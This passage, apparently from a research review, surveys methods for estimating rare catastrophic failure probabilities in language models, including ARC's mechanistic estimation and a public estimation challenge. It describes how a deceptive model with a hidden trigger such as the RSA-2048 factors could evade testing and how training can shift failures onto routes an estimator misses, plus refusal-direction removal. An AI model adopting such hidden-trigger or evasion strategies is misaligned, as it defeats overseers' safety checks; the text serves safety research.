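QLD tends to overestimate but doesn't always, as its losses under the heavier penalty (α = 2) show. An estimate can't exceed 1, and no true probability in the benchmark was below 10⁻⁹, so the loss from an overestimate can't exceed about 20. QLD's average loss was higher than this in 7 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. On hexadecimal inputs to the two-layer model it was about 14,600, so some of its estimates there must have been far too low. In most of the other combinations its loss was around 5, which is the loss from a consistent 400-fold overestimate.

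Under the heavier penalty, a rule that always answered 1, treating every event as certain, would have a loss between 10.5 and 20 per token. Its average loss would have been lower than that of every method in the table on the two-layer and four-layer models. The rule never underestimates, but using it would mean rejecting every model. A low loss under a lopsided penalty is therefore weak evidence that an estimator has learned anything about the network. The comparison under equal penalties is also needed, because there the rule would have a loss of at least 600 on every token.

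A developer could try to measure an estimator's bias on events common enough to count, then correct for it on rarer ones. Parulekar and Liu did something similar when they tuned their method on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which ordinary sampling can check. Such a correction relies on the bias staying the same as events get rarer, but QLD's bias changes. Under equal penalties, its average loss was between 10 and 15 for the most common targets in the benchmark, but between 95 and 139 for those with 5 to 20 occurrences. A correction learned on the common targets would leave most of the overestimate on the rare ones uncorrected. That error would at least be on the safe side, but another method's bias might not drift in the same direction.

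### Why the methods cannot check themselves

Close agreement between repeated runs of an estimator does not show that its estimates are accurate. Parulekar and Liu ran multilevel splitting and QLD five times on each of 264 targets, and the repeated estimates agreed closely. Variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance in the error (measured on a logarithmic scale). Nearly all of the variance came from differences between tokens, and the methods got some tokens wrong by a similar amount every time.

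The internal diagnostics of multilevel splitting weren't much better. One test checks whether its random steps are accepted at a certain rate, and the other checks whether they soon carry each activation away from where it started. Some runs passed both tests but badly underestimated the true probability, because the fitted distribution was wrong even though the steps explored it properly.

Parulekar and Liu tested how much the choice of distribution matters, using 12 target tokens for the two-layer model with hexadecimal inputs. With a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. That number fell to one with the Student-t distribution from their main experiment, and to zero with still heavier tails. All of these distributions can look reasonable on ordinary activations because they differ mostly in the tails, where there are hardly any data. Parulekar and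 Liu could tell which was best only because they had the true answers.

This kind of estimator gives no limit on its error, whereas the proven bounds on small transformers stay valid no matter how little of the model the proof explains. Parulekar and Liu say their method is for estimating risk, not certifying safety.

### From single tokens to real failures

A developer worried about one token could block it. The failures that matter are more likely to take a long series of outputs, such as a plan that a model forms and carries out. ARC acknowledged the focus on single tokens and the unnatural inputs as the main limitations of the first experiment. The benchmark shows that estimators can give some information about events thousands of times too rare for their sampling budget, and it shows how they err in cases where the true probability is known. It provides no evidence that the same estimators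 would work on a large model, or that their errors would go in the same direction.

Later experiments study complete answers from larger models. Most of them hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random choice of words leads to a bad answer, whereas in Wu and Hilton's experiments only the input was random. Fixing the prompt suits a model that occasionally gives a harmful answer to a known request, but it doesn't cover a model that behaves badly only on a rare prompt nobody has thought to try, which is the case that matters for deceptive alignment.

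In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain a copy of the model to make the rare event common, generate answers from the copy, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. They tested this on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million weights, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion, using over 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For events on GPT-2 rarer than 10⁻⁷, 128 answers from the retrained copy were enough to put 95% of estimates within 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) of the truth on average. With plain sampling, one would need more than ten million answers to expect one occurrence.

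The retraining needs a signal to guide it before the event has ever occurred. If the event is that an AI agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal might be how likely the agent is to issue a delete command. Retraining does not make the routes this signal misses any more common in the copy, and may make them rarer. The weights of the answers that do appear can then be steady and look sensible while the estimate leaves out most of the event's probability. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". Similarly, finding one cause of catastrophe does not show what share of the total probability it represents.

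Estimates of exactly zero also occur at this scale. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. For requests about illegal goods, 10,000 plain samples put the rate of harmful answers at 0.25%. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which uses a trained guide to steer half-written answers towards the event, returned exactly zero in all five runs of 1,024 samples each. Plain sampling with 1,024 answers would miss an event that common less than 8% of the time, so the more elaborate method did worse here than plain sampling. The method of Angell and colleagues, which steers the model's activations, gave an estimate of 0.57%, more than twice the 0.25% found with 10,000 plain samples.

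Liu and colleagues' own method generates many answers in parallel from the unaltered model, pausing at intervals to group unfinished answers with similar activations. It then copies answers in the sparse groups and drops some in the crowded ones, adjusting their weights to compensate. The estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, unlike QLD's, which is biased when its independence assumption is false. If the activations are uninformative, the grouping may be bad, which makes the estimate vary more from run to run.

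Reliability matters to anyone who can only do a few runs. A toxic story ending had a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, but estimates using random groups were zero in 91% of runs. Using groups based on activations from one of the model's layers cut this to 3%, although individual estimates still varied by more than the probability itself.

Estimates can also be too low when the definition of failure changes. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as harmful, which raised the true probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and reused the samples they already had. The two methods that had steered sampling towards the original event gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had learned to avoid stories that now counted as harmful. The activation-based versions of Liu and colleagues' method stayed within about 2% of the true probability. Developers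 who revise their definition of catastrophe could underestimate its probability in the same way with any sampler built around the old definition.

An estimate's error is harder to measure on larger models. Yang and colleagues kept to relatively small models because checking hundreds of rare events takes many samples. Liu and colleagues could check their results on the 8-billion-weight model only against 10,000 plain samples per request, and the events they reported had probabilities between 0.25% and 4%. Nobody in these experiments measured the error of an estimate near one in a billion on a model of that size.

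## What an estimate too weak to be a bound can still be used for

A developer could train a model to lower an estimate whose error is unknown, or use the estimate to forecast roughly how often failures will occur after release or to decide which models and inputs to examine first. These uses are less demanding than approving a model, which such an estimate can't justify.

### Training a model to lower its estimated failure rate

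Wu and Hilton describe adversarial training as a special case of estimating a model's failure rate and adjusting its weights to lower the estimate. An importance sampler's estimate comes entirely from the failing inputs it has found, so lowering the estimate amounts to training on those inputs, as adversarial training does. If the sampler has found none, there is nothing to train on. Activation extrapolation can give an estimate above zero even when no failing input has been found, so training could still lower it.

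A simple version from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) models the inputs with a normal distribution, approximates each layer's activations with another, and calculates the catastrophe rate from the final layer's distribution. An attacker who adjusts the input distribution to raise this rate has an easier job than one in adversarial training, because they only need to find a distribution on which catastrophe looks possible.

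This use tolerates some kinds of error very well. Let θ stand for the model's weights, p(θ) for the true failure rate and p̂(θ) for the estimate. Training follows the gradient, written ∇, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight. If the estimate is always 100 times too high, then

log p̂(θ) = log 100 + log p(θ), so ∇ log p̂(θ) = ∇ log p(θ).

A constant error in the estimate drops out, so training changes the weights exactly as it would with the true rate, even if the estimate is always 100 times too low. A bias that grows as failures get rarer is also harmless if the estimate always rises and falls with the true rate, because the bias then changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

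A missed mechanism is more serious. In the earlier example, a model has two causes of catastrophe, A and B. If the estimator covers only A, the gradient of the log estimate is ∇p_A / p_A, which has no term for B. Training then leaves B unchanged if the two causes use separate parts of the network, but can make B more common if they share parts.

For example, suppose a model attempts something catastrophic on a fraction s of inputs, taking route A with probability r and route B otherwise. The true rate is s, but an estimate that counts only route A gives s × r. Halving r lowers the estimate as much as halving s does, but it prevents no catastrophes. If s is one in a million and r is 99%, the estimate starts out only 1% too low. If training then makes the model take route B 99% of the time, the estimate falls from 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸, while the true rate stays at one in a million and route B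 becomes 99 times more common.

Training can also lower an estimate by making the estimator's assumptions less accurate. Gaussian logit difference assumes that the gap between the target's logit and the highest one is normally distributed. If the average gap is five standard deviations, the estimated probability of the target having the highest logit is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Training could widen the gap on ordinary inputs to seven standard deviations, lowering the estimate to about 10⁻¹². A hidden trigger present in one input in a billion would hardly affect the average or the spread, so it could survive this training, leaving the true rate nearly a thousand times the estimate.

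### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's reply

Matolcsi considers training the more promising use of low probability estimation. For training, the estimate doesn't have to be a real probability that a developer could cite as evidence of safety, and the input distribution doesn't have to resemble deployment. In 2025 he wrote that experiments with much simpler estimators than ARC envisages could be fairly useful. Such estimators might improve on adversarial training even when a scheming model has chosen a trigger that is hard to find. He is much more doubtful about ARC's ambitious version.

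Matolcsi expects attackers to struggle to construct the right distributions. Every sample has to be realistic, and the attacker has to guess that the model might misbehave somewhere in the distribution without knowing a specific input that would make it do so. An attacker would think of forging documents from 2032, as in Hilton's example, only if they already suspected that the date matters. Matolcsi also expects training to exploit the estimator's errors unless the estimates are very reliable.

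Some triggers are too improbable under any distribution that an attacker could build. In an example Matolcsi takes from Christiano, a model behaves well until it reads the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is publicly known to have factored. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, so testers can't fake them. A random number of the right length has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ of being one of the two factors. Even a perfect estimator would give this trigger almost no weight in training, because each cause of failure contributes to the gradient of log p in proportion to its share of p. According to Matolcsi, ARC expects to need more sophisticated versions of the method for such triggers, but he knew of no proposed solution.

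Matolcsi's biggest worry is that good estimates may be impossible. Suppose someone prompts ChatGPT with ten random English words, and we want to estimate the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and Matolcsi doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If ChatGPT can also search the web, the probability depends on what is on the internet.

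He also pointed out that quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), the method inspired by ARC's ideas, had done worse than importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's experiment. That argument is weaker now that QLD ranks above importance sampling in Parulekar and Liu's rescoring. But the new ranking still concerns single tokens from tiny models, so it has little bearing on the ChatGPT example.

ARC answers the difficulty of estimation by asking only that an estimate reflect the information in the model itself. If a deceptive model predicts that it will get a good opportunity to cause a catastrophe, the estimate should incorporate that prediction. A model waiting for the factors of RSA-2048 presumably predicts that someone will publish them one day. An estimate that used this prediction could treat the trigger as likely, even though no tester could write it down.

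Matolcsi objects that he never understood this standard, despite spending a year at ARC trying to. It could refer to whatever knowledge training has implicitly built into the weights, but he cannot say what it would mean for training to "know" the probability that a 100-word answer ends in a threat. It could also refer to a scheming model's own estimate of how likely its signal is, which it uses when planning. Extracting that estimate would be valuable, but Matolcsi sees this as the older problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is to find out what a model believes when it may be concealing it. The information would be in the model's activations while it was planning, so following probabilities through the network over a distribution of inputs seems irrelevant.

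With the second reading, researchers at least have something definite to look for. The first covers more kinds of failure, but a developer can't use it to check whether an estimator has enough information or to decide when to stop training.

The case for using estimates as training signals is so far mostly theoretical. Wu and Hilton proposed the idea without testing it. They mention a related technique, latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well under harmful changes to its activations, so it also doesn't require finding an input that makes the model fail. But it doesn't estimate a probability, so even if it worked, that wouldn't show that lowering an estimate lowers the true rate.

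### Forecasting failures after release

The information inside a model is also little help in forecasting accidents. Matolcsi gives the example of Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot persona that became hostile towards some users in 2023. A model probably contains no information about how often users will provoke it into behaving like that. A developer forecasting the number of such failures needs at least a rough estimate of the actual rate. Two methods from 2026 estimate this rate for known requests using an altered model that fails more often.

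Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer to one request at a time:

1. Find a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, using 128 of each.
2. Partly remove this direction while the model is writing, so that it refuses less often.
3. Keep the altered model close to the original by mixing the two models' next-token probabilities, or by switching to the original after a certain number of tokens.
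4. Choose the settings for steps 2 and 3 on a tenth of the requests.
5. Generate 1,000 answers to each request and reweight the harmful ones, as in other importance sampling, to recover the original model's rate.

The third step matters because a heavily altered model produces many harmful answers that the original would almost never write. Those answers get tiny weights, so the estimate depends on the few answers with large weights.

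The estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples but took 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, which Angell and colleagues tested with 20 harmless but leading prompts each.

The accuracy check left out every request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 plain samples. It therefore provides little evidence about rates far below 1 in 10,000, although some of the published estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹².

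The advantage over plain sampling also seems to disappear for more common failures. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, where the true rates were at least 0.25%, the average of five runs of this method was off by 31%, 44% and 129% for three categories of request. Plain sampling with the same total of 5,120 answers would have standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%. Angell and colleagues likewise found that their method's advantage over plain sampling was greatest for rarer behaviour.

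A forecast also has to allow for different wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers was about one in a million, but the worst rewrite raised it to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will give harmful answers when people word the request differently.

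To forecast the worst case, Angell and colleagues use the distribution of rates over many requests. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose rate is at most τ, then the probability that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If one request in a thousand exceeds τ, the chance that at least one of a thousand new requests does so is 63%. Jones and colleagues had made similar forecasts, but they used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer, because sampling took too much compute.

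Angell and colleagues randomly split the 7,725 rewrites, made their forecasts from 30% of them and checked the forecasts against the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate. But if they split individual rewrites, as the description suggests, nearly every request in the second group also had a rewrite in the first. The forecasts would then have been tested on new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting failures on new kinds of requests. Angell and colleagues see estimating failure rates on realistic user prompts as a valuable next step.

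### Extrapolating from a less safe model

The second method comes from Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and the interpretability company Goodfire. They use Qwen 3 4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, and a version that rarely refuses because the refusal direction has been removed from its activations. They blend the two models' logits in proportions set by a number α, where α = 0 gives the altered model and α = 1 the original. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common enough to count.

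In their data, once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α increases. Suppose the rate is 50% at α = 0.5, 5% at 0.6 and 0.5% at 0.7. Continuing this tenfold fall for three more steps gives an estimate of 5 in a million for the original model, at α = 1. If the rate instead fell a hundredfold with each step after 0.7, the true rate would be 5 in a billion, and the estimate would be a thousand times too high.

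Pernice and Aranguri started with 200 harmful requests and kept those the original model never complied with in 100 attempts. They then split these by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts. They scored the method by how often it gave a higher estimate to a random request the model had complied with than to a random one it had not. The method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer attempts and beat importance sampling.

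This score depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were a thousand times too high. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to sorting requests, not to measuring their rates. The importance sampling in the comparison also drew directly from the altered model, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to reduce error, so the result doesn't show that extrapolation beats their full method.

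Pernice and Aranguri say their method could fail if there is no second model in which the behaviour is common, or if the straight-line relation, which they found by observation, does not hold elsewhere. The first condition is a serious problem for applying the method to deceptive alignment. Removing the refusal direction makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests, but there is no reason to expect it to make a model act on a hidden plan.

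Both methods rely heavily on sampling and require little understanding of the model's internals. Each mainly uses a single direction, which researchers can find by comparing average activations. In Angell and colleagues' method, a badly chosen direction makes the estimates less precise, but the weights still make them right on average, provided the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Pernice and Aranguri's method has no such correction, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on how accurate the straight line is.

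These experiments reasonably support forecasting harmful answers when the requests resemble those already tested and the rates are only slightly too low for plain sampling to measure. Neither group compared its forecasts with failures in deployment, or tested models that reason at length or hold long conversations.

### Ranking inputs and models

A reviewer can decide which inputs to examine first without accurate rates. An estimator that is always 100 times too high puts the inputs in the same order as a perfect one. Errors change the order only if they vary from one input to the next.

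Parulekar and Liu measured this variation for the estimators they tested on small transformers. Across target tokens, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Suppose one event is ten times as likely as another, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. An estimator with a standard deviation of 0.6 would put the two events in the right order 88% of the time, and one with a standard deviation of 3.1 would do so 59% of the time. If one event were a thousand times as likely as the other, these figures would be over 99.9% for the first estimator and 75% for the second.

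QLD's errors are more consistent across tokens than those of multilevel splitting, so it may be the better choice for ranking despite its stronger tendency to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu didn't score the methods on rank order, so nobody has confirmed this.

The evidence for flagging inputs is more direct, because Pernice and Aranguri in effect tested flagging. Their method sorted requests well with few attempts, although the labels were imperfect, since a request with a true success rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of never succeeding in 100,000 attempts. Angell and colleagues used their estimates to pick out the most dangerous rewrites, and plain sampling confirmed that these produced harmful answers sooner. Reviewers can also check any flagged input by sampling, so a false alarm only leads to some extra work, but they would not check an input that the estimator wrongly ranks as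 safe.

Comparing models is harder, partly because which model does better can depend on how many times people make each request. In Angell and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B did equally well without random sampling. With random sampling, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully at first, but more after about 1,000 samples per request. After 10,000 samples, Qwen2.5-7B had given at least one harmful answer to 64% of requests, ten percentage points less than Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who tests each request only a few times could therefore choose the model that does worse when millions of people use it.

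An estimator's bias can also differ between models, so choosing the model with the lowest estimate favours models whose failure rates it understates. If ten versions of a model have the same true failure rate and the estimator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 orders of magnitude, the lowest estimate will typically be about an eighth of the average one. Running the same estimator again may not reveal the mistake, because its errors tend to recur.

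## Estimators for untrained networks and the missing step to trained ones

The estimators tested so far get most of their information from running the model. ARC has been trying since 2022 to calculate the same quantities from the weights alone. By late 2026, its calculations beat sampling on some networks with random weights, as all networks have before training, but not on trained networks.

### From a rule of thumb to a standard

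In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether there is a general method for estimating mathematical quantities by deductive reasoning that falls short of proof. The presumption is that two things are unrelated until someone finds a reason they should be related.

Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, show how this works. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If n and n + 2 were prime independently, the probability of a pair near x would be about 1/(ln x)², which adds up to about 6,250 pairs below a million, but there are 8,169. The estimate is too low mainly because n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even. Correcting for this, and for similar facts about divisibility by 3, 5 and so on, multiplies the estimate by 1.32 and brings it within 1% of the actual count. This isn't a proof, but the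 estimate improves with each piece of structure it takes into account.

ARC wanted to treat neural networks in the same way, but for three years it had no standard for deciding when an estimator was good enough. The matching sampling principle, which the Alignment Research Center published in November 2025, supplied one. It concerns a network M with weights θ that takes two random inputs, x and a "context" c. The task is to estimate the average of M over x for a given c. The principle states that for every type of network there is an estimator G, and for every θ some advice π that is at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

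1. G runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), where Time(M) is the time one run of the network takes.
2. G's squared error, averaged over c, is at most ε² times the variance of M's output over x, also averaged over c.
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves with 1/ε² runs. If ε is 0.01, G may take about as long as 10,000 runs, and its squared error must be at most a ten-thousandth of the variance. Squared error is a poor guide to rare events, because always answering zero meets the second condition for any event with probability below about ε². The advice can't simply contain the answer, because the context c is random and the advice doesn't depend on it, so the advice has to help with a whole family of questions.

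ARC asks only that the estimator match sampling, because some networks have little structure to exploit. Suppose a network's output depends on only ten bits of the input, which effectively index a random table of 1,024 zeros and ones. Advice can identify the ten bits, but G still has to look up the entries. If it has time to look up only 512, it must use 0.5 for each of the rest, and its error will be only somewhat smaller than that of 512 random samples. Trained networks have far more structure, so ARC expects that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better than sampling on them.

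Nobody has defined "mechanistic" formally. A mechanistic estimator G can't rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones, and Michael Winer extends this rule to a network's parts in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, G may not rely on their being correlated in general. This excludes importance sampling and quadratic logit decomposition. G may still examine randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't generalize from them to the others.

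### Cumulant propagation by hand

ARC's main mechanistic method, cumulant propagation, also dates from the 2022 paper. It follows a probability distribution through the network, layer by layer, without running the network on an input.

The method is easiest to follow on a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple type of network in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it. In this example the function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each input feeds its own hidden neuron with a weight of 1. An output neuron adds the two hidden neurons' outputs and applies ReLU again. The aim is to find the output neuron's average output.

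To compute the weighted sums, the network multiplies by a weight matrix W, which turns the list of means μ into Wμ and the table of covariances Σ into WΣWᵀ. This step is exact. In the example, each hidden neuron just receives its input, which has mean 0 and variance 1.

*The first ReLU.* When a neuron's weighted sum is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average output is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

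where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of that point. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, this gives 0.399. The average squared output is 0.5, because ReLU keeps half of a symmetric distribution, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.399², or 0.341.

In the second layer, the output neuron's weighted sum has mean 0.798 and variance 0.682, so its standard deviation is 0.826. If we treat the sum as normally distributed and apply the formula again, we get an average output of 0.871.

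The correct answer is 0.798. The hidden neurons' outputs are never negative, so the second ReLU changes nothing. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts 17% of its probability below zero, and setting those negative values to zero makes the estimate 9% too high.

Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order ones are means and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. All higher ones are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from it. The third cumulant, κ₃, measures lopsidedness. It is 0.326 for each hidden neuron and, because the two are independent, 0.653 for their sum. To allow for it, subtract

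(κ₃/6) × (μ/σ²) × (the normal density at zero) = 0.109 × 1.170 × 0.303 = 0.039.

The new estimate is 0.833, which is 4% too high instead of 9%.

In most networks neurons share inputs, so the method must also track how the ReLU changes covariances. If the weighted sums of two hidden neurons have covariance c, their outputs have covariance c/4 + c²/(4π) plus much smaller terms. For example, a covariance of 0.6 becomes about 0.18.

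Wide random networks suit this method well. When a neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions, the sum is much closer to normally distributed than when it adds up two. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) also note in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the covariance between two neurons is typically around 1/√n, where the width n is the number of neurons per layer. At a width of 256 that is about 0.06, so terms in c² and higher powers contribute little.

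This fails for a neuron's covariance with itself, which is its variance and doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore separately and more accurately calculate quantities that involve the same neuron more than once. When the highest order they track is odd, they also carry forward one summary number from the next order. Without these two changes, the error stayed roughly constant as the width grew. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that researchers had the general algorithm in 2022 but found such details only after they made beating sampling their goal.

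### Beating sampling on wide random networks

With both changes, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. When K = 2, for example, the method uses only means and covariances. One run of the network takes about n² multiplications per layer, and updating the covariances takes about n³, as much as n runs. The squared error is then of order 1/n², which sampling would need about n² runs to match, so the mechanistic method is faster by a factor of about n. Wu and colleagues proved that a speed-up of this order is also possible at any higher accuracy, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial functions in place of ReLU.

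The method was tested on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. On networks 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers, it beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly than random sampling does, improved on plain sampling by at most a factor of ten.

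The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the neuron's weighted sum exceeded 3, and compared ways of estimating how often it did. With the same amount of computation as the mechanistic estimate, sampling could do N = 5,695 runs. At probabilities of about 2 in a million, 100 times smaller than 1/N, the mechanistic estimate had a relative error of under 30%. On this measure, always answering zero has an error of 100%, and sampling has an error of about 1,000% because its occasional nonzero estimates are at least 100 times too high. The mechanistic estimate remained the most accurate of the methods compared until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

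This is better evidence for mechanistic estimation of rare events than the earlier results on small language models, where the estimators relied on sampled activations. But these events were much easier to estimate. A weighted sum in a wide random network is close to normal, so its tail is smooth and predictable, and these networks contained nothing like a trigger learned in training.

Depth seriously limits the method even on random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, so doubling the depth would multiply it by 8 when K is 3 and by 16 when K is 4. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Nobody yet knows how to match sampling when depth grows with width, or when the network is narrow and the required accuracy keeps rising.

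The method uses less arithmetic than sampling, but it often takes longer on real hardware because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise the code. Wu and colleagues expect more engineering to fix that.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In mid-2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest host AIcrowd ran a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to find better estimators. Entrants wrote programs that received the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated the average output of each final-layer neuron. AIcrowd scored entries by squared error, with lower scores being better, and reduced the scores of programs that used less arithmetic than allowed. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

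In Phase 1, by contrast, where the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, the most successful methods were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and entrants expected the winners' names on 15 November. The detailed evidence about what worked comes from the Phase 1 public leaderboard and entrants' write-ups, not from the final rankings.

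Several strong entries used a fixed set of 66,048 input directions, spread almost as evenly as possible. skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* describes one that used the same directions for every network and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. Others also reduced the arithmetic by finding neurons that never fired or always fired. Team Puffi combined evenly spread samples with some mechanistic analysis, following the cumulants through the first nine layers and using the result to correct the sampled average. This correction cut the error by 17.6%.

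Team Puffi also entered an estimator that used no sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) collected its results along with dozens of others. The scores compare as follows.

| Phase 1 method | Score, in units of 10⁻⁷ (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 6.5 |
| Evenly spread directions (skye_nygaard) | 1.6 |
| Evenly spread directions with a cumulant correction (Team Puffi) | 0.9 |
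| Cumulants only (Team Puffi) | 16.5 |

The cumulant-only entry still improved on ARC's method. It replaced the compute-heavy fourth-order terms with a compressed version, and its error after 32 layers was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order algorithm. It also beat ARC's fourth-order algorithm with about a two-hundredth of the compute.

Another entrant, trim_qewas, tested where the error comes from by giving an estimator the true means and covariances at every layer. This estimator would have scored about 0.55 on the scale in the table, well ahead of both of Team Puffi's entries. Means and covariances therefore contain enough information for a good estimate. The difficulty is calculating them accurately through 32 layers, since the errors in each layer carry into the next.

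For Phase 2, the organisers switched to networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. This lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the 4-layer, 256-wide networks where Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling. Meanwhile, jamesrahenry had found that the depth at which plain sampling overtakes analysis of the weights rose from about 24 layers at width 64 to more than 48 at width 1,024.

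*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a Phase 2 entry, averaged the two approaches, giving covariance propagation 75% of the weight and sampling 25%. If the two errors are unrelated, that split is optimal when sampling's squared error is three times propagation's, and it makes the squared error 25% lower than with propagation alone. The entry reported a 24.85% improvement on its baseline. Its weights suggest that covariance propagation had become more accurate than sampling on the new networks, at least with the small amount of compute this entry used.

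Phase 1 is evidence against ARC's prediction, but not strong evidence, because entrants had weeks to find good algorithms for one awkward network shape, and ARC's claim is about the best possible algorithms. It also has little bearing on the safety problem. A fixed set of directions gives good averages for random networks because nothing in those networks depends on which inputs the tester chose, whereas a deceptive model might behave well on all 66,048 of those inputs and badly on others.

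### Why training breaks the method

Cumulant propagation starts from a normal distribution and tracks the simplest departures from it, which are also the largest in a random network. The Alignment Research Center expects that certain high-order departures can matter much more in a trained network.

Suppose six neurons each output either +1 or −1. Five are independent coin flips, and training has made the sixth equal to their product. Any five of the six are independent, so no calculation that stops at the fifth order can detect the relationship. A layer of 256 neurons has about 370 billion groups of six, too many to track. But recording which six are related would take almost no space.

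ARC's remedy is to supply notes of this kind as advice and to gather them while the network is being trained. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice after each small change to the weights, so that an estimator that works before the change still works after it. ARC's version of the matching sampling principle that allows for advice requires that finding the advice take at most a constant factor longer than training. If it took exactly as long, developers would use twice as much compute to get a model they could analyse.

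Analysing a trained network may require following its training. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, analysing the finished network would be hopeless, but someone who had followed the training could have recorded each structure as it formed.

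It is still unclear what the advice should contain. One proposal is to describe a more structured distribution of weights, from which the trained weights look like an ordinary random draw, so that methods for random networks might apply again. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human games. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed specify it completely. But recovering the weights from that short description means repeating the training, so useful advice might need a series of longer descriptions that take less time to run. ARC already knows that the idea of compressing the weights fails as first stated, because a model could begin by putting its own weights through a function that is practically impossible to reverse. The estimator might then need a compact description of that function's output instead of the weights.

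As of November 2025, the most developed attempt was for a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. ARC found that advice could contain the coefficients of a polynomial that closely approximates the network. These coefficients determine the average output through an infinite sum, which ARC could approximate by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. ARC was still looking for an efficient way to approximate the sum when the hidden layer was smaller relative to the input.

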